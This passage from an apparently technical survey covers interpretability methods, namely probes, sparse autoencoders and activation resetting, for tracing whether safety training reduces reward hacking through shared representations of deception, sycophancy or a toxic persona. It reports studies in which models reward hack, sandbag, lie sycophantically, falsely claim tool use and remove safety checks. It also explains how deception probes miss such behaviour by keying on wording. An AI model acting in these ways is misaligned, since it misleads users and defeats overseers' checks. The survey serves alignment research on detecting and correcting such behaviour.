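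The value of k/d is also too low as a baseline, because models do not use all dimensions equally. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in data with 8,192 nominal ones. They therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test activations, $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

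The weighted cosine discounts dimensions along which the activations barely vary. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between two probes predicted how well one probe worked on the other's data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Directions built the same way for irrelevant labels provide a more practical baseline. Tsatsos made 38 of these, for instance by splitting prompts according to whether they began with "How." He compared four base models, which had only learned to predict text, with chat and reasoning models trained from them. The direction for unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°. In the reasoning models, where he ran the controls, the irrelevant directions rotated by similar amounts, so a rotated safety direction is not evidence that the training acted on safety in particular.

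The old probes also worked about as well after the rotation. Under simple assumptions, a rotation by θ reduces the separation between classes to cos θ of its original value, or 87% at 30°. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, apparently because part of the rotation was along directions the probes don't use. Across all eight later models, the AUROC on the original collection changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A developer should therefore test an old probe on the new model before concluding that the representation has changed.

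Tsatsos also looked at models trained only with reinforcement learning. Their activations had barely moved from the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. OpenAI's trait training also used reinforcement learning, so the activation shifts behind its gains could be small and easy to miss.

### What success and failure on a withheld category mean

Ying and colleagues ran this kind of test with types of falsehood as the categories. They collected true and false statements of five types, such as empirical, logical and fictional. They also recorded what they call sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to match that of a user who claims expertise. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five types worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying.

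The base models did better, which suggests that later training made the internal representations of sycophantic lying and other falsehoods less alike. That training included everything that turns a base model into a chat model, so safety data may not be responsible for the change. The table lists these results with similar tests of deception probes.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Model | AUROC |
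|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements (Ying and colleagues) | Sycophantic lying | Llama 70B, base | 0.74 |
| True and false statements | Sycophantic lying | Llama 70B, chat | 0.62 |
| True and false statements | Sycophantic lying | Llama 8B, base | 0.74 |
| True and false statements | Sycophantic lying | Llama 8B, chat | 0.59 |
| Instructed deception (Bajwa and Poesio) | Deception in a similar format | Llama 8B, chat | 0.992 |
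| Instructed deception | Role-played deception | Llama 8B, chat | 0.706 |

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the categories together, and it did well on every one. This is weaker evidence for a common representation than it seems, because one probe can combine unrelated directions. Suppose deception varies only along the first coordinate of a toy model and sycophancy only along the second. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) separates honest from dishonest examples of both, although the two have nothing in common. A probe trained on deception alone would score 0.5 on sycophancy, which is chance. Testing for a common representation therefore requires leaving the withheld category out of the probe's training data.

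Ying and colleagues consider this explanation for their own general direction. Steering along it reduced Llama 8B's preference for correct over wrong answers by 0.07 in log-probability, while steering along directions for single categories increased it by 0.05 on average. These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual recall. But they leave open whether the model itself uses a general direction or the probe merely assembled one.

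A probe's failure to transfer is also ambiguous. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It scored only 0.606. A probe trained on the same examples, but restricted to the right 14 or so of the 100 main axes of variation in the role-play data, scored 0.832. A direction that worked on both role-play and sandbagging therefore existed, but the original probe relied on features specific to role-play.

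Yoo and Skapars found those axes using some labeled sandbagging examples, which a strict test on a withheld category would not allow. They also tried a method without such examples, in which a language model read descriptions of the axes and picked those likely to apply elsewhere. This closed 25% of the gap for sandbagging and 78% for another test, in which a model conceals insider trading. A developer whose probe fails on reward hacking could try this second method before concluding that there is no common direction.

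### Directions for a character

A direction for the model's character might also link the categories. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors*, contrastive directions for character traits such as evil, and used them to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's persona during further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions appear early in pretraining and can still steer the finished chat model. Safety training would therefore only have to move the model toward a good character it can already represent.

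However, persona vectors may not isolate character. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that they are partly entangled with refusal, so a shift along one could mean only that the model refuses more often.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. After a language model removed the out-of-character answers, they averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

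The main dimension ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the default assistant lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a mean difference:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

Its cosine similarity with the main dimension was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Much of this structure seems to predate assistant training, since the main dimensions in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 were nearly identical to those in the chat version.

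The axis affects behavior. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character, which worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Steering toward the assistant made harmful answers much less common, often because the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. They also tried a milder intervention that changes an activation only when its position along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

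$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks.

These experiments are about keeping a model in a good character it already has, not about good behavior spreading through training. The axis is also not a measure of goodness, since a model's position on it while playing a role correlated only moderately with how often it then gave harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52). For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

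The models stayed close to the assistant throughout ordinary coding conversations, so a model that reward hacks on a coding task may still be in its assistant character. In that case, moving it further along this axis would not explain why it cheats less.

### Shared movement during harmful training

The evidence on how training moves a model along such directions comes from cases where bad behavior spreads. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues described a convergent direction for emergent misalignment, a mean-difference direction that misaligned models share and researchers can ablate. Later work disputes what this convergence means.

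In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked the movement during training. Before training four open models on narrow datasets, they extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (openness to correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they contrasted five prompts that encouraged it with five that discouraged it, across 30 questions. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated Δs for each trait.

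One combination of the seven traits, mostly less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved. One axis still dominated after the team corrected for overlap between the trait directions, which could have produced this pattern.

They then used the seven shifts to predict when a model had become broadly misaligned, defined as giving misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. On three datasets not used for calibration, this monitor missed 4 of 217 misaligned checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the other checkpoints. It missed 36.9% when the trait directions were replaced with seven style directions, such as humor and formality, and 43.9% when they were replaced with seven random directions. An evil persona vector missed 3.7% but raised false alarms 25.5% of the time. The trait directions therefore carry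 information specific to misalignment.

However, harmless training can shift a model's activations in a similar way. In Llama and Gemma, training on grade-school math shifted them in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers shifted the activations 72% as much as the dangerous ones, yet none of the models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.46% of the time.

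If safety training works similarly, a shift toward honesty on coding prompts would mean little until the developer subtracted the shift in the baseline. The training method could also matter. Nadaf cites a larger model in which the shift pointed toward a misaligned persona when training updated a small add-on to the weights, but away from it when training updated all the weights.

### A general part and a residual for each category

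A common direction need not account for everything a category does. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the two parts for 11 kinds of harmful request in three chat models. For each kind they wrote 100 pairs of similar requests, such as one for a fake invoice scheme and one for a proper invoice process. This gave a mean difference $v_c$ for each category, and pairs from all the categories gave a general direction with unit vector $\hat g$. The *category residual* is what remains after subtracting the general part:

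$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat g)\,\hat g.$$

In the toy model, the category's mean difference is (2, 2, 1) and the general direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 2.8, so the residual is (2, 2, 1) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.32, −0.24, 1), which is perpendicular to the general direction.

If the general direction contained everything about harm, the residuals would contain only information about the topic. The team tested this by adding each residual to harmless instructions and asking the model whether the instructions could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence often changed the answer to yes, while several others had almost no effect. The categories ranked similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

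A change in the model's judgment did not always change its behavior. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the rate of "harmful" judgments by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals only 1.0% of the time. The team kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so the directions may partly represent refusal.

The most important result for this kind of analysis is that most residuals increased the activations' alignment with the general direction in later layers, and by more than random perpendicular directions did. They did this despite having no component along the general direction at the layer where the team added them. Each layer recombines its inputs, so a signal that starts out separate can turn into a signal for general harm. A low cosine at one layer therefore doesn't establish that two categories are independent, and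 removing a general direction at one layer may not keep it out of later layers.

Park and colleagues studied how models represent harmful requests, not the models' own misconduct. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a small result that is closer to a withheld-category test. Some steering directions also make a model easier to attack, and the paper isolated the component responsible for this in the directions for three behaviors, including power-seeking. The components were similar but not identical. The paper then removed their average from a steering direction for sycophancy, which had not contributed to that average. This cut the steering-induced increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, so a little over half of the unwanted effect came from something the behaviors had in common.

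### High scores for the wrong reasons

A probe can score well on a model that has learned nothing, because a network with random weights still gives different words different activations. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout training, directions for seven kinds of harm separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even near initialization. The developer should therefore run the same probe on a randomly initialized copy of the network and attribute only the improvement over that score to training.

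Shuffled labels are another common control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffled the labels of the training examples but left the activations and the test labels unchanged. A probe trained this way should perform at chance, and if it does better, there is probably a mistake in the procedure. But this control can't show whether a probe trained on the real labels merely detects keywords, because shuffling also breaks the link between the keywords and the labels.

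Probes need a separate control for keyword detection. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but less than 45% accurate, and sometimes close to zero, on other datasets of malicious requests. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

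The team then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." The probes still labeled most of these harmless requests malicious because they had learned how malicious requests are usually phrased. When the team also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%.

The remedy is to train a text-only classifier on the same examples and report both scores. Tsatsos did this with XSTest, a collection whose harmless prompts also contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and the text classifier 0.728. On a second collection, the probes' lead shrank to 0.03–0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word-count classifiers do much worse when the test and training prompts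 don't share keywords, so removing shared keywords makes the comparison more informative.

Sometimes the label correlates with a style of answer instead of particular words. Every sycophantic reply in Bajwa and Poesio's data agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the honest replies, where the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the other 71% of honest replies and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. Their best sycophancy probe scored 0.976 on similar examples and 0.879 on math questions, so agreement alone could account for much of its success. They recommend comparing sycophantic replies only with honest agreement as a control, but did not run it. In the opening example, cheating programs might be shorter than honest ones, so the developer would need to compare cheating and honest programs of equal length.

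Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found information that the model does not use, so the developer still needs the steering test. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama along a deception direction, the model became more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive, but its own replies in new situations became hardly more deceptive. For sycophancy, detection worked best at layer 19, whereas steering affected the model's judgments of transcripts most at layers 6 to 10.

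## Finding what training changed with sparse autoencoders

A probe tests only a property that the developer thought of in advance. If the model in the opening example cheats less because it has learned to admit failure on hard tasks, probes for deception and sycophancy may miss the cause. In *model diffing*, the developer instead compares the model's internals before and after training and looks for whatever is different. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make this practical by breaking a shift in the activations into separate features.

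### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into feature activations $c$, and a decoder, which turns those back into an approximation $\hat x$ of the original. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the basic version as

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^{\top} c,$$

where each row of $M$ is one feature's direction, $b$ is a list of offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimize

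$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes using many features at once.

The toy model's two features are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for deceptive text and (0, 0, 1) for code. With no offsets and α = 0.1, feature activations of 5 and 2 reconstruct the activation (3, 4, 2) perfectly, at a penalty of 0.7. Leaving out the code feature would reduce the penalty by 0.2 but increase the squared error by 2² = 4, so the SAE uses both features. For the activation (3, 4, 0.04), leaving out the code feature reduces the penalty by 0.004 and increases the squared error by only 0.0016, so the SAE leaves it out. A property that barely affects the activations can therefore be missing from the SAE's description, even if it matters for behavior.

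Many newer SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

### Comparing two models feature by feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) is the most detailed use of this method. It studies how bad behavior spreads, and it is the source of OpenAI's finding, mentioned earlier, that a feature in GPT-4o controls misaligned answers. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which up to 64 can be active on any one token. They used pretraining text because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pretraining.

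They then trained copies of the finished chat model on bad answers. Each dataset had 6,000 questions, either about code or from one of eight fields such as health, law and car maintenance. To find out what had changed, they ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers and computed for each feature $i$

$$\Delta_i = \bar c_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar c_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the feature's average activation over all prompts and tokens, leaving out the system prompt. For the toy model's shift from (3, 4, 2) to (2, 3, 2), the change is −1.4 for the deception feature and 0 for the code feature.

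Wang and colleagues ranked the features by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tested each of the 40 at a range of strengths and used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features remained, and the researchers worked out what these represent only after selecting them, using the texts that activate each feature and the words that its direction makes more likely.

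### The toxic persona and its neighbors

Feature #10 controlled misalignment most strongly, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona." This label is better supported than most. The feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering GPT-4o with the feature makes it write like a comically evil character. After OpenAI's reasoning models were rewarded for bad answers, the phrase "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in their chains of thought.

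Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice (#89) or mocking reported speech (#31). The features are related, but they are distinct directions with different effects. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with #31 did increase them. No trained model's pattern of misbehavior matched a single feature. A developer who expects one shared disposition may therefore find several overlapping ones, each affecting only some categories of misbehavior.

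The change in #10 separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error, and for the top features a single prompt was usually enough, partly because Wang and colleagues had selected the features using many of the same models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad answers provided a more independent test. In these, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, whereas misaligned answers did not appear until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. But the feature stayed mostly inactive in models trained on human-written data, even though some of them gave misaligned answers, which were often half garbled. So #10 tracks one route to misbehavior, and a model in which it is inactive may still misbehave by another route.

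Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests. The model still scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, but it more often pretended to have used tools it lacked and more often removed safety checks. The toxic persona feature was somewhat more active than in a model trained on honest code. When the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that test these new behaviors, they found a feature that responds to one character deceiving another. Steering with this feature increased false claims of tool use, while steering with the toxic persona feature did not. If reward hacking and deception are linked in GPT-4o, a developer who checked only the toxic persona feature, the best-known one, would have missed the more relevant feature.

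Wang and colleagues also tested why training would strengthen the toxic persona feature. Adding the feature to the original model's activations made the answers easier to predict in every bad-advice dataset and harder to predict in almost every good-advice dataset. Training can therefore fit the bad answers better simply by activating this feature. Researchers could run the same test on safety data by adding a candidate honesty feature to the original model's activations and checking whether the safety answers become more likely.

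The ranking also depends on which prompts are used. When Wang and colleagues ranked features on the training data alone, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features still came between 45th and 73rd, though two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. The developer in the opening example could therefore select features on the deception and sycophancy conversations, and then check whether they changed on coding tasks. Ranking on the coding tasks would also turn up features that changed only because the model now writes code differently.

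### What happens to the features when a model is repaired

The closest result to good behavior spreading comes from a model that Wang and colleagues had first misaligned by training GPT-4o on insecure code. They then retrained it on correct answers, using either the secure code described earlier or health advice, a topic unrelated to the insecure code. After 35 training steps on health advice, only 0.5% of the model's answers to the general test questions were misaligned.

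The toxic persona's activation fell along with the misaligned answers whether the model was repaired with secure code or health advice, but with health advice the activation did not return to its original level. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became rarer, but some kinds were still above their original rates after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

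Good data on one topic thus reduced a general feature, #10, and improved conduct on other topics, as we would expect if a shared disposition affected them all. But the drop in #10 could be a side effect of the repair. To test whether it caused the improvement, someone would have to raise #10 in the repaired model to its earlier level and see whether the misbehavior returned. The experiment also repaired a misaligned model, so it doesn't show whether training that improves a healthy model works the same way.

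Behavior also does not seem to change in proportion to the feature's activation. With 5% bad data, the activation rose but the misalignment score stayed at zero. After the repair with health advice, the score was nearly zero but the activation was still raised. If honesty features work the same way, undoing half of a feature's change could remove almost none of a safety gain, or almost all of it.

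### Features that bad training suppresses

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the features at the opposite end of the ranking, whose activation fell most when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. Raising the activation of some of these features repaired the misaligned models. Feature #-1, which had fallen the most, worked best. Raising it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other features that repaired the models made them less coherent.

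Feature #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is more active than any other at the token that opens each assistant reply. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that behaviors that spread across prompts depend on the activations at those opening tokens. Suppressing features in this group had only a limited ability to make the original GPT-4o misaligned, whereas the toxic persona feature can steer a model toward or away from misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona and related features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

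Safety training could work through either group of features. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that persistent assistant-like traits may partly mediate the transfer they found, in which case features like #-1 would become more active after training. Training could also weaken a toxic persona, which would make the features for that persona less active. A developer therefore has to examine both ends of the ranking.

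Feature #-1 less clearly represents a character. GPT-5 described the web pages that activate it as instructional and explanatory, and the answers steered toward it as clear, neutral and practical. Most of the other nine features on OpenAI's list respond to advice or to the format of questions and answers, and one responds to news of tragedies. If #-1 represents a plain, informative tone, it could suppress villainous answers without making the model more honest. A task where tone plays no part, such as a choice between an honest program and one that cheats, could test this.

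### Looking for causes instead of large changes

The features that change most during training need not be the ones that cause a behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method that ranks features by their estimated effect on an answer and needs only one model. For feature $i$ at a given token of the prompt, the estimate is

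$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g$ measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to give that answer.

Suppose the toy model's deception feature is at 5 on some prompt, its average is 2, and each extra unit lowers the loss on a cheating answer by 0.4. Then δ is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 1.2. If the feature were already at its average, δ would be zero, even if changing the feature would strongly affect the answer. The estimate assumes that each unit has roughly the same effect, which is not always true.

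To isolate one behavior, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts and subtracted one set of estimates from the other. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model misaligned by bad health advice, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, ranking features by this difference put more features that could steer the behavior in the top 100 than ranking them by change in activation did.

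Steering with one feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest increase in each behavior from any feature tested. The feature responds to heated political argument and makes the model's answers aggressive and extreme, so the researchers call it "provocative." This is some of the best evidence that one representation can underlie two kinds of misbehavior that look unrelated. But the two behaviors might share only a manner of speaking, and nobody has shown that reducing the feature through training on one behavior improves the other.

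The method suits the opening example well. Before safety training, the model cheated on 40 of 100 tasks, so the developer can probably sample both honest and cheating programs for many of the same tasks. The features that best explain the difference between the honest and cheating programs are candidates for the cause of cheating. If safety training on deception and sycophancy changed those same features, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared cause than a list of every feature that changed.

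### Results from four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's comparison on four open models from three families. Like OpenAI, they studied bad behavior that spreads. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers from the same field, so that changes caused by the topic would cancel out. Between 7% and 27% of the features shifted under either kind of training, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change.

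Most of the 200 features that rose or fell most had no evident connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of conversations. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had fallen. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model from these and steered with them. The table lists each model's strongest feature alongside the highest rate of misaligned answers that harmful training produced in any of three fields.

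| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Misaligned answers after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Only 20% of the candidate features produced any misalignment, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. The control, run in three of the models, was steering with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. These produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. This control was more demanding than steering with random directions, because training had changed the random features too.

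Steering also reduced misalignment. In Llama trained on bad medical advice, raising a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, raising a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut them from 27.5% to 1.3%. But steering with the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can cause a behavior isn't necessarily the reason a particular model shows it.

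Another experiment suggests that training can strengthen a feature without producing the matching behavior. Vetter and colleagues collected the web pages that most activate each of 23 harmful features and trained the models on them. The target feature rose in 21 cases. But for the three features they followed up, training on human-written pages did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after a language model had cleaned up the pages and turned them into answers. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages did make the models coherently misaligned, up to 10.4% of the time. Perhaps a persona affects behavior only once training ties it to the assistant's role. Whatever the explanation, a rise in an honesty feature after safety training would not by itself show that the model had become more honest.

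### Comparisons after safety training

Very few researchers have published such a comparison for a model that training made safer. In the closest examples, researchers did not deliberately withhold a kind of misbehavior from training and then trace the model's improvement on it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*. They trained vision-language models on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about threatening pictures, such as ominous laboratories. The data contained no refusals or safety labels, but attacks that use images to obtain harmful answers became less successful. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their average success rate fell from 42.1% to 15.9%.

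Comparing that model before and after training with an SAE revealed eight features that could be steered to make the model more or less safe. The strongest, #12, is associated with words like "warning," "caution" and "refuse." Adding it to the original model lowered attack success by 18%, and subtracting it from the trained model raised attack success by 14%. This is direct evidence that a beneficial change can involve a feature not named in the training data.

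Yang and colleagues interpret feature #12 as a "safety-oriented persona," but general caution explains it at least as well, since the other seven features include ones for risk, refusal and suggesting alternatives. They report no control with random features. They averaged activations over the models' replies. If each model was processing its own replies, refusal features would have become more active simply because the trained model refused more often.

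Chopra's results show that this kind of comparison is easy to misread. He trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, to refuse harmful requests, and separately on logic, math and tool use. After the safety training, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original model's, but the SAE's feature activations had a similarity of only 0.71. An SAE may therefore reveal changes that look negligible in the raw activations. But math training also produced a feature similarity of 0.71, so a large shift in features does not indicate that anything related to safety has changed.

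He then took the main directions in which the activations had moved and checked which features they switched on or off. Of the features he examined after safety training, 2 of 30 at layer 7 and none of 10 at layer 22 had a label related to safety. After math training, 1 of 10 at layer 7 did, so such labels were not clearly more common after safety training. Chopra also concludes that safety training acts mainly on early layers, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, he looked up ten features for each unusual direction, so these totals reflect the number of those directions, not the number of features that changed.

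*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes another set of SAEs, for models trained with different alignment methods. These SAEs have 4,096 features and were trained on 200,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI used for GPT-4o, so they give only a coarse view.

### What an SAE can miss

All the comparisons of GPT-4o and the four open models use a dictionary of features fixed in advance. When the toy model's activation moved to (2, 3, 2), its SAE could reconstruct this only as 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.16, 2.88, 2). The remaining (−0.16, 0.12, 0) is part of what training changed, but no feature represents it. Vetter and colleagues point out that their method shows which existing features became stronger or weaker but cannot reveal new ones. A developer should therefore compare the reconstruction error before and after training, because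 an increase means that something changed that the dictionary does not cover.

This matters more for safety training than for the experiments so far. Wang and colleagues note that their models had only brief, narrow training, which probably left most representations intact. A developer's full safety training is longer and broader, and Wang and colleagues suggest that analyzing it might require *crosscoders*, which learn a single dictionary for both models together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two other options. Researchers can train an SAE directly on the differences between the two models' activations. They can also update the original SAE in stages, first with the new data and then with the new model, which helps show whether a feature changed because of the training or because of the new data.

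Some features may not represent anything. Newer SAEs often learn one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes that features whose two directions don't match are artifacts of the SAE's training. Features with better matches tended to be easier to explain, but the correlation was only 0.32, so this test can remove some bad features but can't show that the remaining ones are real.

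The choice of layer also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that features in early layers mostly described the structure of the prompt, while those in late layers mostly described the structure of the output. They found all the features that induced misalignment in the middle layers. An SAE at the wrong layer could make a general change in character look like a change in formatting.

Feature labels are the least reliable part of this method, because people or language models write them after seeing a handful of examples. In Chopra's study, a language model sorted features by their short descriptions, and its "persona" category covered greetings, apologies and hedging. Anyone who read only the category names might take those features for evidence of a new character. Steering with features before reading their labels can limit this problem. Vetter and colleagues read the labels first and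 steered only with features that sounded relevant, so they would have missed something like OpenAI's feature for tragic news. Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting any of them, which takes far more computing but ensures that no feature is left out of the test because of a misleading label. Once a feature has passed the test, researchers can also intervene during training, as *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does by blocking chosen features to prevent emergent misalignment.

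## Testing whether the gains run through the representation

Probes and SAEs give the developer candidate representations, such as a direction that separates cheating programs from honest ones or a feature that changed during safety training. To test whether the gain on reward hacking depends on one of them, the developer has to change it inside the model and rerun the coding tasks.

Such experiments can address four questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether the representation is *necessary*, meaning that the gain disappears without it. The second is whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that changing it alone, in the model before safety training, produces the gain. The third is whether the model has backup routes to the same behavior. The fourth is whether the intervention damaged the model in general, which could itself explain the change in behavior. Testing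 for both necessity and sufficiency goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which both removed and added a direction. Nearly all the results so far concern the spread of bad behavior.

### From ablation to resetting

Ablation removes whatever part of an activation $h$ lies in the chosen subspace:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $U$ span the subspace, as in the overlap formula. In the toy model, safety training moved the average activation on coding tasks from (3, 4, 2) to (2, 3, 2). The component along the deception direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Ablation in the trained model takes that component from 3.6 to zero and leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 2).

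Ablation is the wrong test when training helped by lowering a bad component. It lowers the component further, so the model should go on cheating less even if the drop from 5.0 to 3.6 caused the entire gain. Ablation also misleads when training helped by raising a good component. If training raised an honesty component from 2 to 5, ablation sets it to 0, below where it started, and the model may then cheat more than it did before training.

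To undo exactly what the training did, the developer resets the component to its value before training:

$$h' = h_{\text{after}} - UU^{\top}\left(h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}\right).$$

In the toy model, this returns the deception component to 5.0 and gives (2.84, 4.12, 2). Everything outside the subspace keeps its post-training value.

Resetting is a version of *activation patching*, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as setting an activation to the value it would have had under a different input and observing what changes in the output. Resetting keeps the input the same and takes the value from a different model. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) distinguishes two directions of patching between an original model and a trained one. Putting the original model's activations into the trained model tests whether the new behavior persists without the trained model's activations. Putting the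 trained model's activations into the original model tests whether they are enough to produce the behavior. In the toy model, the second test changes (3, 4, 2) to (2.16, 2.88, 2), which lowers the deception component to 3.6 and leaves the rest unchanged.

Both models have to process the same text. As the trained model generates its program, the developer runs the original model on the same tokens and, at each one, copies the original model's component into the trained model. The chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's) also has to match, or the reset will undo a difference in formatting. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) proposes a template-controlled protocol for such comparisons. If the developer has a compute-matched baseline, it is a better source of reset values than the original model, because the reset then undoes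 only what the safety data added.

A sensible first check is to reset the whole activation at a layer rather than just a subspace of it. If the cheating doesn't return, the important changes are probably in later layers or at other tokens, and there is little point in testing individual directions at that layer.

### How much of the gain disappears

The mediated share compares the misbehavior that the reset brings back with the misbehavior that training removed:

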